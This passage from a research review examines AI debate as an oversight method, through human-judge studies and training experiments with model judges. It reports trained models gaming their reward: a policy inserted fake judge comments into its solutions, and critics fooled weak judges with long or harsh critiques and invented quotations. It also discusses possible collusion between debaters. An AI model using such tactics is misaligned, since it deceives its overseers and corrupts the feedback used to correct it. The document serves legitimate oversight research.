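- Verbosity makes the argument longer.
- Fallacies add faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- Jargon adds technical or legal language without adding evidence.

Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). A judge who would normally pick the real culprit 60% of the time would, with a shift of that size, do so about 69% of the time when the honest side used a technique and about 51% when the dishonest side did.

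The separate estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was significant on its own. There were too few judges per technique to tell whether all four work or only some do. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so people who preferred them may have been responding partly to the content.

The 8.6 points may overstate the general effect of such techniques, because Liu and colleagues selected the debates. They first showed each rewritten debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise, they wrote another version. This selection is reasonable for testing whether people can be manipulated at all. It also resembles what a model would do if it searched for arguments that persuade an AI judge.

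The opponents were also at a disadvantage, since Liu and colleagues left their speeches unchanged. An opponent therefore couldn't point out a new fallacy or complain that the jargon was empty, although debate is meant to expose such things. The experiment shows that judges often fail to discount these techniques without help, but not how well they would do after an opponent objected.

Some evidence suggests that noticing a technique protects people from it. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But participants identified the manipulated side after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

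Liu and colleagues also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. They attribute the difference to speaking order, but the honest side spoke first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two. Two of the mysteries may have been harder, and four stories are too few to tell. On average, the judges were right close to 50% of the time, little better than guessing, even though most had read a debate in which both sides used the same pool of facts. The researchers had deliberately chosen innocent suspects whom many readers of the original stories found guilty.

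### Whether persuasive skill helps the truth

Debate will keep working as AI systems become more capable only if greater skill in argument helps the honest side more than the dishonest one. Khan and colleagues have the best evidence that it does. They compared 20 debaters built from four language models, some of which wrote up to 16 versions of an argument so that another model could pick the most convincing. More persuasive debaters gained more from being assigned the right answer, and judges were more accurate when such debaters faced each other. Kenton and colleagues found a weaker version of the same trend across a range of tasks. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges were right 84% of the time with skilled human debaters and 78% with GPT-4, but the difference was not statistically significant.

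The trend reversed when consultants argued without an opponent. When Khan and colleagues made consultants more persuasive, judges became less accurate, because consultants for the wrong answer gained more than those for the right one. The truth still had some advantage in one-sided arguments. In the COVID-19 study, a consultant who disagreed with the judge changed the judge's mind 75% of the time when the consultant was right and 51% when wrong.

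Reading skill may confound the debate results. The choice of language model was the strongest predictor of how persuasive Khan and colleagues' debaters were. A better model is also better at understanding a story and finding the right quotation, so its reading rather than its rhetoric may have helped the judges. Skill in finding evidence should help the honest side, because only that side can quote a sentence that settles the question in its favour. But both sides can use length, jargon and a confident tone, and Liu and colleagues found that these helped whichever side used them.

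Much therefore depends on whether judges recognise decisive evidence. In the detective study, participants who explained their verdicts were right 77% of the time if they focused on physical evidence and 46% of the time if they did not. Those who focused on physical evidence may have been better judges to begin with, but it would be easy to test whether telling people to look for it helps.

In all five studies with human judges, the debaters knew facts that the judges didn't, and the judges could usually understand those facts once someone stated them. But a judge who can't follow the mathematics in a proof may still have to decide by how convincing each side sounds, even after a debater quotes the faulty line.

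## Training models on the verdicts of debates

When two AI systems debate which of two answers is better, the judge's verdict is a preference label, and developers can train on it like any other. If they debate a single answer, the verdict can serve as a score. Suppose Alice solves a problem, Bob criticises her solution, and a model judge reads both and votes eight times on whether she is right. If six votes favour Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. Reinforcement learning then makes both more likely to repeat whatever led to high rewards.

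After training, developers can discard Bob and keep only Alice's first answers, so the training needs to improve those answers. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of debates doesn't show whether it does, because the policy may learn during training to exploit the judge's mistakes.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, an early success, didn't test this either. It trained debaters on questions about stories and assigned half of them the wrong answer to defend. The judges became more accurate, but the debaters were learning to argue for answers they hadn't chosen.

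### What the reward has to tell apart

A judge can be accurate and still give the policy no incentive to be honest. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet was free to choose which answer to defend on a sample of grade-school maths problems, and it picked the right one over 90% of the time. A judge who always believed Claude would therefore be over 90% accurate, but would reward it as much for lying as for telling the truth.

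They propose measuring the agent score difference, which is how much higher an AI scores when it argues for the right answer than when it argues for the wrong one. If the judge gives an honest AI's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying AI's answer 0.6, the difference is ln(0.8) − ln(0.6), or about 0.29. In their experiment they used another scoring rule, under which a difference of 0 means that lying scores as well as honesty, and the maximum is 2.

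| What the judge hears | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| A debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| No argument | 1.24 |
| One argument, with no opponent | 1.23 |
| A consultant whom the judge can question (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate gave the models the strongest incentive to be honest, but it was only slightly stronger than the incentive from a judge that saw no arguments and rewarded agreement with its own opinion. Questioning a consultant seems to have made the judge much easier to mislead. The test used 100 grade-school problems and only one judge, the small model GPT-4o-mini. The researchers told the models when to lie and didn't train them on the scores, so the results are weak evidence about what training would do.

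An inaccurate judge can still train the policy towards right solutions. Suppose half of Alice's solutions are right, and Bob argues against them all so strongly that the judge accepts only 15% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are correct just 55% of the time, but a right solution is three times as likely as a wrong one to be rewarded.

### Labels for answers that stay the same

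*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate helps a weak judge produce better labels, before any training. A proposer solved a problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. Nothing was hidden from the judge. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic.

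They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. Their measure was macro-F1, which penalises a judge who simply approves everything. For right solutions, precision is the share of the judge's approvals that are deserved, and recall is the share of right solutions that the judge approves. The F1 score combines the two:

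F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The judge gets a second F1 score for how well it identifies wrong solutions, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that approves all 100 is 70% accurate, but its F1 scores are 0.82 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. A judge that approves 60 of the right solutions and 10 of the wrong ones is 80% accurate and has a macro-F1 of 0.76.

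The paper covers five pairings of debater and judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, rewritten in June 2026, adds three pairings on mathematics. The table gives macro-F1 multiplied by 100.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
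| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

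On code and logic, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair on code shrank to 7 points. Most of the benefit came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, the judge's false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while the judge rejected about as many correct solutions as before.

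The maths results look less impressive when compared with showing the judge only the solution, which is the closest match to ordinary AI feedback. With the gpt-oss models, debate beat consultancy by 6 points but did no better than this baseline. Much of debate's apparent benefit there came from the harm done by consultancy's one-sided advocacy.

A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 may favour debate, because a judge that approves nearly everything scores badly on it even if the other judge can't tell right from wrong either. The researchers replied that ordinary accuracy also rose, by 8 to 11 points, in the three successful pairings.

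### When a critique is worth having

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped on code and logic, but only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at classifying solutions as right or wrong and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges also checked less once a critic had spoken. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. In the other cases it mostly summarised what the debaters had said.

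The debaters were better at checking solutions than at finding them in all five pairings, but debate failed in two, so this advantage isn't enough for debate to succeed. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the experiment can't show whether either alone would be enough.

Even the successful judges may have relied heavily on the critic. Their macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, and on the programming problems the larger Qwen judge's recall fell from 0.88 when the critic was right to 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of that drop is probably because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges mostly just accepted the critic's verdicts. If so, the labels are no more accurate than the critic, and training the critic to win could make the labels worse.

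### Teaching the weak supervisor to read debates

*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) used debate to improve the labels in Burns and colleagues' experiment, where a small model supervises a large one:

1. Two copies of the large model argued for opposite answers to a question over three turns.
2. Four small models learned to judge the answers from the question and a transcript of the debate, using correct labels.
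3. The small models labelled new examples, and the researchers trained the large model on the average of their labels.

| Dataset | Small model | Large model, ordinary weak labels | Large model, debate-assisted labels | Large model, correct labels | Gap recovered, ordinary → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 44% → 77% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 51% → 69% |
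| CosmosQA (everyday situations) | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 30% → 57% |
| AnthropicHH (preferences) | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 35% → 70% |

Using a single consultant instead of a debate gave results close to those of ordinary weak labels. Debate gave consistent gains, but the percentages in the last column exaggerate them because the whole gap was at most 4 percentage points. On the preference data, even the model trained on correct labels did about as well as a coin toss, so recovering 70% of that gap means very little.

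The method also needs correct labels to teach the small models how to read a debate. Developers could get these for easier questions and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones. The large model learned from a fixed set of labels, so it could not try out answers and discover which ones fooled its supervisors.

### Reinforcement learning with a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a policy about as strong as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the test problems itself and didn't change during training. The policy started slightly below the judge's accuracy but soon overtook it.

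The same policy played both Alice and Bob. Each could reason privately before writing, and the judge saw only what they wrote. Alice's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes she received, and Bob's was the remaining share. For comparison, the researchers trained one policy on the judge's verdicts without a critic and another on the correct answers.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
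|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the truth. This figure is uncertain because the researchers trained on correct answers only once. If that run had peaked a point higher, the figure would have been 37%, and if it had peaked a point lower, 57%. The researchers also estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher than the peak from the judge's verdicts alone, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

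More importantly, without a critic the policy's accuracy fell after its peak while its reward kept rising, whereas with a critic accuracy levelled off near the peak. This levelling off is valuable because developers who need debate don't have the correct answers, so they can't tell when to stop training.

The researchers tracked the quality of the judge's verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The coefficient declined steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. Without a critic, Alice learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob, and about 90% of her solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, Alice didn't learn to do this, though she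 still skipped steps and sometimes claimed that a problem was flawed.

Some of the stability may come from slower learning. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained Alice. Slower learning wouldn't easily explain the higher peak, but training the policy without a critic at the same reduced learning rate would be a useful check.

### Tricks that work on every problem

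The policy may have learned to fool the judge so readily because one trick can work on thousands of problems, while a mathematical method may help with only a few. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, a policy rewarded for correct answers did much worse on new problems. For a policy rewarded by the judge, the reward earned on new problems fell less, which suggests that learning to convince the judge generalised more easily than learning to solve the problems.

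Two simpler remedies made things worse. In one test, the judge picked the better of two solutions, since a right solution might expose the flaws in a wrong one. The policy learned to exploit these preference labels faster than verdicts on single solutions. In another test, Alice had to write short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. Her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, perhaps because the format interfered with her reasoning. This suggests that decomposition may do harm, though the judge's verdict still depended on the final answer and no step had its own label.

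Telling Alice to give wrong answers had little lasting effect. Accuracy started low but recovered to about its usual peak, because right answers earned more reward. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. A model that misleads because it was instructed to is probably easier to correct than one that has learned to mislead without being told to.

They also trained Bob using the correct answers. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but he improved only slowly when his reward depended on persuading the judge of the truth. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change or too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, and a better critic won't help much if the judge can't recognise a good critique.

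### Critics that win by sounding confident

When Kenton and colleagues did not yet limit the length of critiques, Bob wrote longer and longer ones and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. For the main experiments, they therefore limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words and subtracted reward for going over. They think critics will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

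The limit kept Bob from taking over, but it didn't make him honest. His usual instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and at first he often did. Late in training he rarely conceded, because he earned reward only when Alice lost. He pointed out steps that she had skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of the problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compare the ideal Bob to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case he can, whether or not his client is guilty. They don't mind if he lies, as long as Alice's answers improve. They admit that the real Bob fell short of this ideal and made silly attempts to persuade by using bold type and capital letters.

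Another team ran a similar experiment at about the same time and got a more worrying result. Their policy became more accurate, and with the weaker judge its final accuracy was between that of a policy trained without a critic and one trained on correct answers. But in four-turn debates, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions as training went on. The critic would first agree with a solution, then denounce it in harsh, emotional language in its final turn.

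| | Kenton and colleagues | The other team |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Weak judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems | Hard enough that the policy had room to improve | Mostly within the policy's ability, so the team limited its reasoning |
| Longest critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or several hundred words |
| Policy's accuracy | Rose, then held steady | Rose |
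| Judge's verdicts | Stayed reliable for much longer than without a critic | Became much less reliable |

The designs differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered most. The word limit is a likely candidate, since Kenton and colleagues saw the same kind of failure without one. Their judge was probably also better at checking a critic's claims. Both experiments indicate that an unrestricted critic will learn to exploit a weak judge. But without limits, the policy's accuracy collapsed in Kenton and colleagues' early runs, while it kept rising in the other team's.

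It can keep rising as long as right solutions still win more often than wrong ones, as in the example where the judge accepted 15% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. But this is a fragile basis for training, because the reward would stop favouring right solutions if the critic learned to defeat both kinds equally often. The other team's main results also come from a single random seed.

Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, tested the prover-estimator version of debate, in which the critic gives probabilities instead of naming a mistake. They trained language models on long reading tasks with checkable answers. Although they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, the incentives went wrong in practice.

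### Whether Alice should get a reply

Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave almost all of debate's benefit. In the successful pairings, adding rebuttals left 94–99% of the verdicts unchanged. Kenton and colleagues also saw no benefit from letting Alice reply when they used their usual judge. But when they stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited it to fewer than 50 words, a reply helped a lot, raising the policy's accuracy nearly to its level with the usual judge and no reply.

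These findings are compatible if a reply mainly protects the judge from bad critiques. Elasky and colleagues' critics could agree with a solution and weren't trained to win, so they had little reason to invent faults. Kenton and colleagues' usual judge could solve many of the problems and recognise some of Bob's bad objections, but the weakened judge couldn't, and Bob learned to deceive it with invented quotations from Alice's solution. Alice's reply gave the judge a reason to recheck the mathematics, though she also resorted to capital letters and accusations.

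Arcadia Alignment, a research group, got mixed results in 2026 when it used best-of-n sampling as a low-compute substitute for training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote many solutions, critiques and replies for each of 28 problems, and the researchers selected the ones that did best with a weaker judge. Selecting solutions with the judge alone lowered accuracy on programming problems and on formal proofs in Lean. Adding a critic recovered much of the lost accuracy. Adding a reply then helped on programming and grid puzzles but hurt on Lean proofs. The same explanation partly fits these results, because the judge gave its verdict without reasoning and the critics often raised false objections before finding a real one, but it doesn't explain the Lean result.

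Arcadia Alignment also found that selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable difference compared with using ordinary ones. If this held in real training, developers could keep a fixed critic and avoid teaching one to manipulate the judge. But in early tests by Kenton and colleagues, fixed critics did no better than having no critic. Best-of-n works on one problem at a time, so the policy can't learn a trick that works on all of them. With reinforcement learning it can, and a fixed critic may not expose the trick. Both results are preliminary, and it would be worth comparing fixed and trained critics over a long training run.

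### When there is no answer key

The researchers needed correct answers to evaluate these experiments, even when the training didn't use them. Kenton and colleagues could see that accuracy collapsed when there was no word limit because they knew which solutions were right. On a task with no known answers, developers might notice that Bob was winning too often, but they couldn't tell whether a 100-word limit had made Alice more truthful or only more evenly matched with Bob. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking in advance that the critic classifies answers better than the judge does, which also requires correct labels.

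Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a much stronger model as a stand-in for the truth while training a smaller policy with a smaller judge. This would miss any mistakes that the stronger model shares with the smaller ones.

All the judges in these training experiments were models. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think this is realistic, because people can't read millions of tokens for every attempt at a task. They expect people to design the rules of the debate and audit the results instead. But an auditor who can't tell whether a research plan is sound has the same problem as the annotator the judge replaced. Also, a rule that protects a Gemini judge may not protect a person.

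Debate also relies on Alice and Bob both trying to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that models which were already somewhat misaligned could collude to fool the judge. They hope to avoid this by starting with models that don't collude and using debate to keep them that way.

Mathematics also gives the honest side an advantage that it may not have elsewhere. If Alice makes an arithmetic error, Bob can point to the line and the judge can redo the sum. But no calculation can settle how much pain a better chance of survival is worth. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find flattering or plausible arguments much harder to resist on questions like this, and they haven't yet tested debate training on them.
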